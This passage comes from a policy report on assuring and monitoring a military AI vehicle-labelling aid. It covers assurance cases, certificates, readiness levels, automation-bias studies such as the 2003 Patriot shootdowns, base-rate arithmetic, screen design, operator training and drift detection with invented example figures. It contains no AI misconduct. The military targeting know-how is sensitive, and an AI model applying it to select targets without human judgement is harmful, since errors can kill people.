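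Under the framework, each programme chooses its own thresholds for performance and risk. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. Two assured systems may therefore have passed very different tests. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process.

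The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time, become intricate for complex systems and make overall confidence hard to calculate. For example, if reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the four smaller claims about desert, they can be 80 to 95 per cent sure that all four are true, depending on how their doubts are related. A case with 60 smaller claims would be much harder to judge, and a busy official might accept it because of its length. For a simple decision aid, a one-page table may therefore be more useful than a full case.

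### Certificates, readiness levels and single scores

In task-based certification, evaluators test whether the system can perform particular tasks in realistic scenarios and approve it only for those tasks. The guidebook compares this to human operators earning qualifications step by step. Evaluators might certify the aid for desert by day and, a year later, for woodland, but withhold certification for snow. Commanders can use a certificate more easily than an assurance case because it shows whether the unit may use the aid for a given task.

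However, a certificate does not show how narrowly a system passed. An aid that gets 86 per cent of labels right could hold the same certificate as one that gets 99 per cent right. The comparison with people can also mislead. A driver who qualifies on one lorry can usually drive a similar one, but the aid may fail on vehicles that look only slightly different. An update can also replace the model that passed, whereas the driver is still the same person the next month. The certificate should therefore name the version and give the measured result. The department notes that realistic scenarios are costly to build, that judging complex tasks can be subjective, and that the method assumes a system will gain new abilities over time, which some systems don't need to do.

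Technology readiness levels are an older measure that defence officials know well. They run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the actual system has worked successfully in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, which requires a prototype demonstration in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also do not cover data quality, transparency or users' trust.

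If a unit used the aid successfully in a desert campaign, the aid could be rated level 9, and it would keep that rating when it arrived in the forest. The rating would accurately record how far development had progressed, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a prediction of how the aid would perform there.

Browne and Bailey would add five criteria: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence from testing, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each, so a good test score couldn't make up for untrained operators. This would expose more of the aid's weaknesses, particularly its lack of snow pictures. But people would still have to choose the standards, and Browne and Bailey accept that deciding when a system is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. Evaluators would also have to apply the criteria to desert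 and snow separately, because a single pass on each criterion would hide differences between the two conditions.

The most information is lost in single scores, such as the aid's pooled 93 per cent. This is also true of scores for paperwork. The bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated were on average 54 per cent complete, but that average combined full marks for basic identifying fields with about 20 per cent for the model card. A graph of scores over time can mislead too. The department suggests plotting failures as a system matures, but warns that most of the statistical models for this do not account for changes in the environment. If testers moved from woodland to desert halfway through, the aid would appear to have improved even if it had not changed.

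A score is still useful for comparing versions on the same set of pictures, and a readiness level is useful for tracking a programme's progress. Results reported separately for each condition are better for deciding whether to use the aid on a mission, along with a certificate or an assurance case if the stakes justify the cost.

### Objections to detailed reports

#### Secrecy

A list of weaknesses would help an enemy, for example by revealing which netting hides a tank from the aid. Knowing that the aid is weak over snow would help less because the enemy cannot control when it snows, although they might wait for snow before moving tanks.

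Armed forces can reduce this risk by giving each reader only the detail their job requires. The analysts' card could tell them to identify vehicles themselves whenever they suspect camouflage, while a classified report for engineers describes the netting and gives the results. Writers should assume that the enemy will eventually capture a card. Secret programmes must still keep records, because the manual and its requirement for cards apply even to programmes under special access controls, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification.

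Hiding a weakness from a force's own operators is much harder to justify. The analysts are less likely than an enemy to discover it by experience. An enemy can try several kinds of netting and note which vehicles are attacked, but the analysts may never learn which tanks they missed. Keeping the weakness from them makes most sense when they could do nothing about it and the developer expects to fix it within weeks. The aid's poor performance over snow doesn't meet the first condition, because analysts can respond by identifying the vehicles themselves.

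#### Reports that nobody reads

An analyst on a twelve-hour shift won't read an 80-page test report, and a commander may not either. Engineers still need the full report, and so does whoever checks the shorter versions. Those versions, written for everyone else, should include only information that would change what the reader does. An operator's card, for example, would leave out the model's architecture but keep the warning about snow.

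Better formats may also help. *MetaGAI* cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped people understand how a model behaves. A commander could use one to select "snow" and "day" and see only the results that apply. Software that writes cards from test records could also help keep the three versions consistent after each update. But it can't supply results for trials that nobody ran. If nobody tested the system at night, an empty field would be better than a fluent paragraph about its night performance.

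#### Developers who grade themselves

Developers know their models best, but they also have reasons to present them favourably. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some of the companies let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data.

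A military buyer can do better, since the manual requires testers to withhold datasets from the developer. The manual is weaker on who writes the cards, because it makes the programme manager, who isn't independent, responsible for planning for them. A sensible arrangement would have the developer describe the model and its training data, and the test agency write the entries on performance and limits.

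The report should also state who measured each figure and whose pictures they used. If the developer reports 88 per cent over snow and the government team reports 67.5, the report should give both. The developer's snow pictures may have been easier, or the model may have trained on some of them. In either case, the brigade should plan on the lower figure.

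## Helping operators rely on the system as much as it deserves

An accurate report on the vehicle-labelling aid is of little use if analysts still accept the aid's wrong labels over snow. Overreliance means following a system more than its performance justifies, for example by reporting a "tank" that a careful look at the picture would have shown to be a lorry. Underreliance means following it too little, for example by overruling correct labels over desert. The right amount of reliance changes with the conditions, so an analyst who trusts the aid equally everywhere will rely on it too much over snow, too little over desert, or both.

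Researchers usually call the first tendency automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, divide automation bias into errors of commission, where the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the user fails to act because the system gave no alert. An analyst makes an error of omission, for example, by overlooking a tank because the aid drew no box around it.

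Trusting a system too little or too much can kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, crews of the Patriot missile system made the opposite mistake and trusted their system when it was wrong.

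### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can select and engage targets with little human help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three allied aircrew. According to Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, the Patriot crews had the time and the means to examine the tracks, conclude that these were not missiles, and either hold fire or destroy the interceptors in flight. They did not, because their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it when it reported something unusual.

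People in the army already knew about the danger. There had been reports of repeated close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and an unpublished report had predicted more trouble. The army knew that the autonomous mode had problems against aircraft, but considered it suitable for missile defence under human oversight. Meanwhile, the army and its main contractor praised the system's success. Patriot then intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. This was good evidence that it could hit missiles, but didn't show how often it would mistake an aircraft for one.

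The tests could not have settled that question either. Before the war, the army had flown a few intercept tests against aircraft and tens of tracking passes, and had simulated hundreds of aircraft trajectories. In the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had lacked. Even if Patriot had classified 500 simulated aircraft without a mistake, its error rate could still have been 0.6 per cent, which would mean 120 aircraft mistaken for missiles over 20,000 sorties.

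Poor warning was one of several causes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also mention failures in the equipment that tracks aircraft and tells friend from foe, and an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Razin and Alexander think removing any one of the many contributing factors would have prevented the deaths. If so, telling the crews about the close calls might have been enough, especially if the warning had included a precaution, such as comparing a track's height and speed with a real missile's before firing.

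### Measuring reliance by what people do

The simplest way to find out whether analysts trust the aid is to ask them. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 published questionnaires for this purpose, and their quality is very uneven. Short ones suit repeated use during a task, while longer ones can help explain why someone trusts a system. But a questionnaire captures only what people are aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend combining it with measures of behaviour.

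Officers' opinions of AI in general are an even weaker guide to how they use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to find out what affects officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. The results may help predict whether officers will welcome a system, but not whether they will notice when it is wrong.

The choice of trust questionnaire can affect a study's findings. In the flight simulator experiment reported in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 novices directed four uncrewed aircraft from an F-16 cockpit. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission and filled in a longer questionnaire afterwards. The questionnaire scores had a significant correlation of 0.41 with how accurately participants told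 real targets from decoys, but the running ratings had no significant relationship with accuracy. Accurate advice would raise both trust and performance, so the correlation doesn't show that trust improved performance.

Testers can measure reliance directly by asking an analyst to identify a vehicle without the aid, then showing the aid's label and letting the analyst change the answer. The two rates that matter are how often analysts give up a right answer for the aid's wrong one and how often they keep a wrong answer after seeing the aid's right one. The table gives invented results for 200 clips over desert and 200 over snow.

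| | Desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts right before seeing the label | 170 (85%) | 170 (85%) |
| Aid right | 190 (95%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| Analysts right at first, aid wrong | 7 | 55 |
| Of these, analysts accepted the wrong label | 3 (43%) | 27 (49%) |
| Analysts wrong at first, aid right | 27 | 20 |
| Of these, analysts rejected the right label | 13 (48%) | 10 (50%) |
| Analysts right after seeing the label | 181 (90.5%) | 153 (76.5%) |

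When the analysts and the aid disagree, the analysts switch to the aid's answer about half the time, over both desert and snow. Over desert, this makes them better than they were alone, though still worse than the aid. Over snow, they do worse than they would with the screen labels turned off. An average trust score would hide the fact that the analysts' reliance hardly changes with the conditions.

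The desert column also shows why this kind of test is hard to run. Among its 200 clips, there were only seven in which the aid was wrong and the analyst was right, so the true rate of accepting wrong labels could be anywhere from 16 to 75 per cent. Testers can plant wrong labels to get more cases, but too many would make analysts suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A trial with many planted errors may therefore make overreliance look rarer than it would be on a mission. Testers could instead plant a few errors among several hundred ordinary clips, though the trial would take longer.

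This method doesn't detect errors of omission, because the analyst always gives a first answer. To find those, testers need to show analysts clips in which the aid fails to mark a tank and measure how often they report it anyway. Testers should also record whether analysts enlarge the picture or check another source before accepting a label. Two analysts may both accept 95 per cent of labels over desert, but only the one who checks them is likely to notice when the camera develops a fault.

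### How often an alert is right

Even careful operators will rely on a system too much if they misunderstand its error rates. Suppose an army uses a similar aid to find mobile missile launchers, and it detects 90 per cent of launchers but wrongly marks 5 per cent of other vehicles as launchers. As with the labelling aid's tanks and lorries, the share of its alerts that are correct depends on how common the targets are (the base rate).

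| Out of 1,000 vehicles | 2% are launchers | 30% are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 20 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 270 |
| False alerts | 49 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 27% | 89% |
| Launchers among the unmarked vehicles | 2 of 933 | 30 of 695 |

In general, if a share *p* of vehicles are launchers, and the aid marks a share *d* of the launchers and a share *f* of the other vehicles, then the share of alerts that are right is *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The aid is the same in both columns. Where launchers are common, its alerts deserve more trust, but the absence of an alert deserves less, because about one in 23 unmarked vehicles is a launcher, compared with one in 467 where launchers are rare.

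Exercises can mislead operators about how often alerts are right. Organisers who have paid for a range and a few launchers will put them where the drone can see them, so launchers might make up 30 per cent of the vehicles it sees. Operators who learn there that nine alerts in ten are right will trust the aid far too much on a patrol where only one in four is. Training video should therefore include long stretches with nothing to find.

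Describing this aid as "90 per cent accurate" would mislead its users. It would be better to tell the patrol to "expect about one real launcher in every four alerts". That figure depends on an estimate of the base rate, and a small error in the estimate can change it greatly. If launchers make up 5 per cent of vehicles rather than 2, about half the alerts are right. When intelligence officers can't choose between these estimates, the display should give the range, from one in four to one in two, and state the assumption behind it.

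The calculation also helps a programme office decide what to improve. At a base rate of 2 per cent, an aid that found every launcher would still be right in only 29 per cent of alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent instead would raise the figure to 65 per cent.

A human check can help even more if it is independent. Suppose an analyst checks each of the 67 alerts on the patrol, confirms 90 per cent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false alerts. Then 87 per cent of the confirmed alerts will be right. But the analyst may be fooled by the same vehicles that the aid mistakes for launchers, and an analyst who has just read the word "launcher" may look for reasons to agree. If the analyst wrongly confirms half the false alerts, only 40 per cent of the confirmed alerts will be right, and the commander may trust them more because a person has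 checked them.

### Experiments on telling users about reliability

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 participants a simulated combat task with an aid that recognised friendly soldiers by their transponders. An "unknown" result could mean an enemy or a friend without a working transponder. The aid's reliability varied, and only half the participants knew how reliable it was. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as it changed. This supports telling users the measured error rate, although a simulation with 24 people is limited evidence for a rule.

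Kahn and colleagues tested something closer to a statement of test status. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The adviser was described either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still being tested and trained. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials after the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The description hardly affected a comparison group of 702 young members of the public with some university education.

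The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who writes test reports, but it also shows how much harm a wrong report could do. The researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets could not have known this, and they followed the "tested" adviser more often. A brigade would probably do the same with an aid labeled "tested", even if the tests had been done in desert or on last year's version.

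#### Live confidence

A single reliability figure doesn't help a user decide about a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse its first response to the ice when that response didn't work.

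A live confidence score can help operators only if it corresponds to how likely the system is to be right. In the experiment by Scielzo and Lin, the screen showed a score from 0 to 100 for each possible target, and under the rules a score above 80 counted as a recommendation to attack. On some missions, the researchers made the scores misleading. Participants could check a score against each aircraft's sensor readings, but they still identified targets significantly less accurately on those missions.

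Their trust was also slow to change. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 on missions where the scores were right from the start and 2.4 where they were wrong from the start, even though on half the missions the accuracy changed after the third of five targets. People went on trusting scores that had become wrong and distrusting scores that had become right. The labelling aid could produce the same effect on a flight that begins over desert and ends over snow. Its scores would stay high after the aircraft crossed the snow line, and an analyst who had just seen 20 correct labels would have little reason to doubt the next one. However, each mission had only five targets, and a longer run of errors might have changed people's minds.

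#### Explanations

Explaining a system's errors can restore trust in it, whether or not the system deserves that trust. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. But the explanation also increased their reliance on the aid when it didn't deserve it.

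The largest recent study of serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), had more favourable results. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of aversion to the AI, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, adding explanations reduced the aversion and led personnel to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

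The two results are compatible if explanations mainly increase reliance, which helps people who rely on a system too little and harms those who already rely on it too much. Drawing on other research, Razin and Alexander similarly report that users often don't examine explanations critically, and that the mere appearance of transparency can increase trust. Explanations also take time to read, and an overloaded operator may follow the system for lack of time to do anything else. Testers should therefore try any explanation both on cases where the aid is right and on cases where it is wrong. An explanation that makes analysts accept more wrong labels as well as more correct ones has increased their trust without improving their judgment.

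### Do soldiers trust AI too much or too little?

The evidence on this conflicts. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that reliance rose and then levelled off as people's background in AI increased. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and those with the most were better calibrated. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the upper end of this curve depends more on familiarity with AI and use of it than on tested knowledge.

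The West Point cadets did better than the comparison group, members of the public whom Kahn and colleagues drew from this earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those are shares of all trials, including the ones where the advice was right. For trials where the advice was wrong, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI estimated the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent.

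The cadets' military education may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The surveys took place three years apart, and many people began using AI in between. The public also found the task harder. Its practice score of 52 per cent was hardly better than guessing, and it is often sensible for people who can't do a task themselves to follow advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that underreliance was much more common than overreliance. This figure is doubtful. The paper describes counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are close to the total expected for all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions, or about 524). If the count includes all those rounds, a cadet who kept a right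 answer that the AI agreed with would be counted as rejecting right advice, and the true rate of underreliance could be far lower.

In experiments by Australian researchers in 2024, participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen, much as the labelling aid does. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that the labels made no significant difference to participants' choices in simple scenes where they were confident in what they saw. People have little need of a label when they can already identify an object, so the result may not extend to a tank half hidden by trees.

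Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. The Israeli personnel were judging strikes that could kill civilians, whereas the cadets were sorting pictures of aircraft for a little course credit. Nobody in either study was in danger or had been on shift for ten hours. A reader commenting on Schneier's post asked whether the Israeli participants were more cautious because researchers were watching, since press reports had described operators in Gaza approving AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and attribute how Israel used the system to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

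That explanation points to a cause of overreliance that experiments on individuals can't detect. If a brigade orders its analysts to report every label with a score above 0.8, they will report wrong labels over snow however well calibrated their trust is. Testers should therefore examine the unit's procedures as well as its people. They also shouldn't assume they know whether analysts will trust the system too much or too little, since a warning designed to reduce overreliance could make analysts who already rely on it too little rely on it even less.

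### What the screen should show

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The labelling aid isn't a weapon, so the directive may not apply unless the army connects the aid to one. Even so, these requirements are a sensible minimum for any system whose output could lead to an attack.

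These duties are only a minimum, because a designer could satisfy the second with a green light that means the software is running. The light would stay green even when the drone flew over snow, outside its operating envelope. The aid's status should include whether testers have measured its performance in the current conditions and what they found. If the software can't detect conditions such as snow or night, an analyst can enter them. The screen can then show the matching line from the analysts' card with the test result behind it, such as "about 1 label in 3 wrong in tests; identify the vehicle yourself".

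When the aid is used over snow, where it is overconfident, the screen shouldn't show its score. The developer could try to correct the scores using test results, but 40 sightings are too few to do this reliably. When software flags a picture as unfamiliar, the screen should say so in words, such as "unlike the pictures used in testing", because a slightly lower score would suggest that somebody had measured the risk.

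Designers can also hide the label until the analyst has entered an answer. This prevents the label from influencing the first look, but it takes away most of the time the aid saves. Over desert, where the aid is usually right, the delay is hard to justify. Over snow, analysts have to identify every vehicle themselves anyway, so hiding the label adds little delay. In the invented trial above, it would have kept their accuracy over snow from falling from 85 to 76.5 per cent.

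Some researchers want the display to adapt to the user. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that estimates a user's trust, mainly from which answers the user accepts and partly from ratings. It compares this with an estimate of its own trustworthiness and responds when the two are far apart. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where they followed overtrust, although the design had prescribed explanations for that situation. The trial was tiny and did not involve combat. The chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness also started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task, a flaw that a military version would have to avoid. An aid that started from its pooled score of 93 per cent would encourage analysts to trust it when it was working over snow.

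Testers can check all three of the directive's duties by observing and questioning analysts. They could show ten analysts a flight that crosses from desert into snow and measure how long each takes to stop reporting the aid's labels. They could also ask what each message on the screen means, and see whether a tired analyst can switch the labels off without looking up the procedure.

### Training people on the limits

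Razin and Alexander recommend teaching the operating envelope during training, so that users start with realistic expectations, and beginning with small or low-risk tasks. Users could take over functions one at a time, practising each in simulation first. This may also prevent what psychologists call contagion, in which a failure in one function reduces trust in others that work well. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that distrust of one drone can spread to the rest of a swarm, but experienced pilots can tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. Razin and Alexander also cite research suggesting that people don't begin to trust a system whose performance is below about 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. An analyst who first used the aid over snow might therefore ignore it over desert too.

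Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to rely on it too much, so a short general course could do more harm than good. Practice with the particular system, including its failures, is probably safer. Trainees won't always see those failures by chance. An analyst who watches 20 random clips over desert has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no wrong label, and would have to watch about 60 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Instructors should therefore select some failures in advance and tell trainees how rare they really are.

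Trainees also need to find out whether each answer was right. In the simulator experiment, participants received a report on every target soon after their decision, but analysts on operations may never find out what a vehicle was. *From Reliability to Fit* observes that users of a vehicle classifier can, in principle, verify an identification even if they can't be certain at the time. A unit could have a second team check a sample of each week's labels against other intelligence and send the results back to the analysts.

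#### Learning the system's habits

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood would go much further. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) compares operators of an opaque AI system to handlers of military dogs. A handler can't see inside the dog's mind, and an animal psychologist may know more about why dogs behave as they do. But after months of working with a particular dog, the handler can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood argues that this kind of trust comes from familiarity rather than transparency, and that armed forces can build it with machines too.

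In practice, operators would be involved long before the system is delivered. They would learn what data the developer used, watch the system make mistakes during training and try to trick or break it themselves. After a mission, they would help the technicians find out what went wrong. Directive 3000.09 already calls for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but Wood points out that it doesn't explain how they should acquire it. The approach also makes clear who is responsible, since the handler decides when to let the system act, as a dog handler decides when to take off the leash.

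A handler who had spent a week trying to fool the labelling aid might know that it confuses long timber lorries with artillery. That detail would not fit in a status line, and an engineer might not think to mention it. The approach could also have helped the Patriot crews, who learned to trust their system without learning how it failed.

The analogy has limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. A frightened dog often behaves differently before it makes a mistake, but the aid can display a wrong label with the same steady score as a right one, so the handler gets no warning. A fault in a widely used model can also appear in every brigade at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects only its own team. Soldiers can become too attached to machines, and Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. A handler's knowledge can also go out of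 date overnight, because an update may remove old patterns of behavior and introduce new ones.

Using handlers also makes operational testing harder, because it needs typical users and an analyst who helped train the aid is no longer typical. If only handlers take part in the trials, the results may overstate how well the analysts who replace them a year later will perform with the aid. A programme that wants handlers should keep another group of analysts away from development and test both groups.

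Wood offers an argument but no experimental results, and nobody yet knows how much better handlers would do. An army could find out fairly cheaply by sending ten analysts to work with the developer for two weeks, giving ten others the ordinary course, and then showing both groups the same clips from desert and snow. If familiarity works as Wood expects, the first group should accept fewer wrong labels over snow without rejecting more of the right ones over desert.

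## Monitoring the system in service

A test report describes how a system behaved during its trials, and parts of it go out of date as units take the system to new places and the enemy adapts. Monitoring means regularly measuring a fielded system's inputs, outputs and errors, so that somebody notices when the report no longer applies. The analysts' card for the vehicle-labelling aid already covers snow, so monitoring is mainly for changes the card doesn't cover and for changes in how much a known weakness matters.

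The US DoD Manual 5000.101 requires each programme's test strategy to contain a monitoring plan for identifying changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. Test organisations must document unexpected outcomes in operations and enable "timely detection of data drift". They must also support controls on the fielded system, such as automated alerts, automatic disengagement, and a way to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode. Each programme must decide for itself who checks what, how often, and how bad a result must be before anyone acts.

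Many organisations find it difficult to monitor AI systems in service. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report views they gathered for the National Institute of Standards and Technology from about 200 outside experts and from staff of more than ten federal agencies. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, where to set thresholds, and what to do about an anomaly.

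### A plan for the aid

For everything a unit records, the plan should name a reviewer, an interval, an alarm level and a first response. A plan for the aid might look like this, with invented alarm levels:

| What the unit records | Who reviews it, and when | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain, ground and light in each vehicle picture | Ground station software, weekly | The mix differs sharply from a reference month | Warn analysts and audit more labels |
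| 50 labels chosen at random | A second team of analysts, weekly | 8 or more are wrong | Restrict use: analysts identify vehicles themselves in the conditions where the errors occurred |
| Analysts' fault reports | A named officer, daily | Two similar reports in a week | Replay the video and warn other units |
| Version stamp on every label | Software, continuously | The version isn't the one in the test report | Revert to the tested version |
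| Dropped pictures | Software, continuously | More than 1 per cent | Switch the labels off until a technician finds the fault |

A warning adds little work, so a unit can give one on weak evidence. Switching the labels off roughly triples the analysts' work. A restriction adds less, because analysts can keep using the labels over sand while ignoring them over snow. The screen could also show the boxes without the labels, which would be a safer mode of the kind the manual mentions.

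Reverting to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault. If version 3.2 of the aid starts confusing lorries with artillery, going back to 3.1 should fix this. But 3.1 is no better over snow, and it would again miss alerts for tanks behind branches, a fault 3.2 was meant to fix. The unit should therefore look for the cause first, for example by running the same pictures through both versions. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, reports that most correction methods apply a preset remedy without examining the cause.

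Reverting to an earlier version also takes preparation. The ground station needs a complete copy of that version and its settings, and the version has to work with the current camera and map software. Somebody in the brigade needs the authority to order the change without waiting for the vendor. Units should practise the procedure, because a brigade that has lost its link to the vendor will have to carry it out without help.

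### Changes in the inputs

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish changes in a model's inputs from changes in the right answer for a given input. More snow in the pictures is a change in the inputs, because a tank in snow is still a tank. The right answer changes if, for instance, the enemy seizes a fleet of white civilian lorries for its supply units. The lorries look the same as before, but "civilian lorry" is now the wrong label for them. (The base rate can also change, as when tanks become more common before an offensive.)

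Banks have a well-established way to detect changes in inputs. A bank may have to wait a year to learn which borrowers default, so in the meantime it checks whether new customers resemble those on whom it built its credit model. The most widely used measure is the population stability index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) sets out the index and criticises it. To calculate it, the bank sorts people into groups and compares each group's share now, *P*, with its share in the reference data, *q*. The index is the sum of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* ÷ *q*) over all the groups.

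Suppose a unit uses the aid over a high desert where snow falls in winter. The share of vehicle pictures that show snow rises from 5 per cent in October, the unit's reference month, to 40 per cent in December.

| | October share (*q*) | December share (*P*) | (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* ÷ *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| No snow | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| **Index** | | | **0.89** |

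By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change, so 0.89 is far above the alarm level. These levels are rules of thumb, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, puts the upper one at 0.2. The choice makes little difference here, because the alarm would go off when snow reached about 19 per cent of pictures with a level of 0.2 and about 21 per cent with 0.25.

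The index measures how much the inputs have changed, not how often the system is wrong. The unit can estimate accuracy by weighting the trial results, which were 95 per cent correct over desert and 67.5 per cent over snow, by each month's mix of terrain. Expected accuracy was 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 67.5, or about 94 per cent, in October. In December it is 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 67.5, or 84 per cent, just below the 85 per cent that the brigade in the earlier example required. Since accuracy over snow could be anywhere from 52 to 80 per cent based on the trials, the December figure could be anywhere from about 78 to 89 per cent.

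A high index can also be a false alarm. If pictures of pale sand rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the index would again be 0.89, even if the aid did equally well on pale and dark sand. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing drift detectors for raising alarms over harmless changes like this. Calculating expected accuracy prevents these false alarms only for conditions that somebody has tested.

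Small samples can also make the index misleading. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the customary levels are not adjusted for sample size, and that the index becomes infinite if a group is missing from one of the two datasets. On an October day with 20 vehicles, there is a 36 per cent chance that none is in snow (0.95²⁰). The index would then be infinite although nothing had changed, and a system that disengaged automatically would hide its labels on more than a third of such days. Using weekly totals largely avoids this. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, so that users can test whether a change is larger than chance would explain.

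Du Pisanie and colleagues offer the overlap between the two mixes as a simpler measure for briefing a commander. It is the sum of each group's smaller monthly share, here 0.05 + 0.60, so 65 per cent of the mix is the same in both months.

Another weakness is that somebody has to choose the groups. An index that counts snow and bare ground will not detect a new kind of netting. *Fiddler Labs*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), describes a commercial tool that checks images for drift by monitoring the lists of numbers a model derives from them. Such a tool could pick up changes that nobody listed in advance, but the entry gives no miss rate or false alarm rate.

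### Changes in the right answer

The unit cannot tell from statistics on the pictures alone that the white lorries now belong to the enemy, so someone has to find out what a sample of the vehicles really were. In a labelled audit, the unit draws 50 of the week's labels at random, one per vehicle. A second team identifies those vehicles, using more time and other intelligence, before looking at the aid's answers.

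The unit needs 85 per cent of labels to be correct, so an obvious rule is to raise the alarm when an audit of 50 labels finds eight or more errors. The winter fall in accuracy shows how well this rule works. If each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* errors is C(50, *k*) × *e*ᵏ × (1 − *e*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* labels from 50. The chance of an alarm is the sum of these probabilities for *k* from 8 to 50.

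In December, when *e* is 0.16, the audit has a 55.9 per cent chance of catching the fall. In October, when *e* is about 0.064, the same rule gives a false alarm in 1.3 per cent of audits, or about once every year and a half with weekly audits. The table compares other rules.

| Rule | Catches the fall to 84% | False alarm in October |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more errors in 50 | 83% | 10% |
| 7 or more errors in 50 | 71% | 4% |
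| 8 or more errors in 50 | 56% | 1% |
| 22 or more errors in 200 | 98% | 1% |

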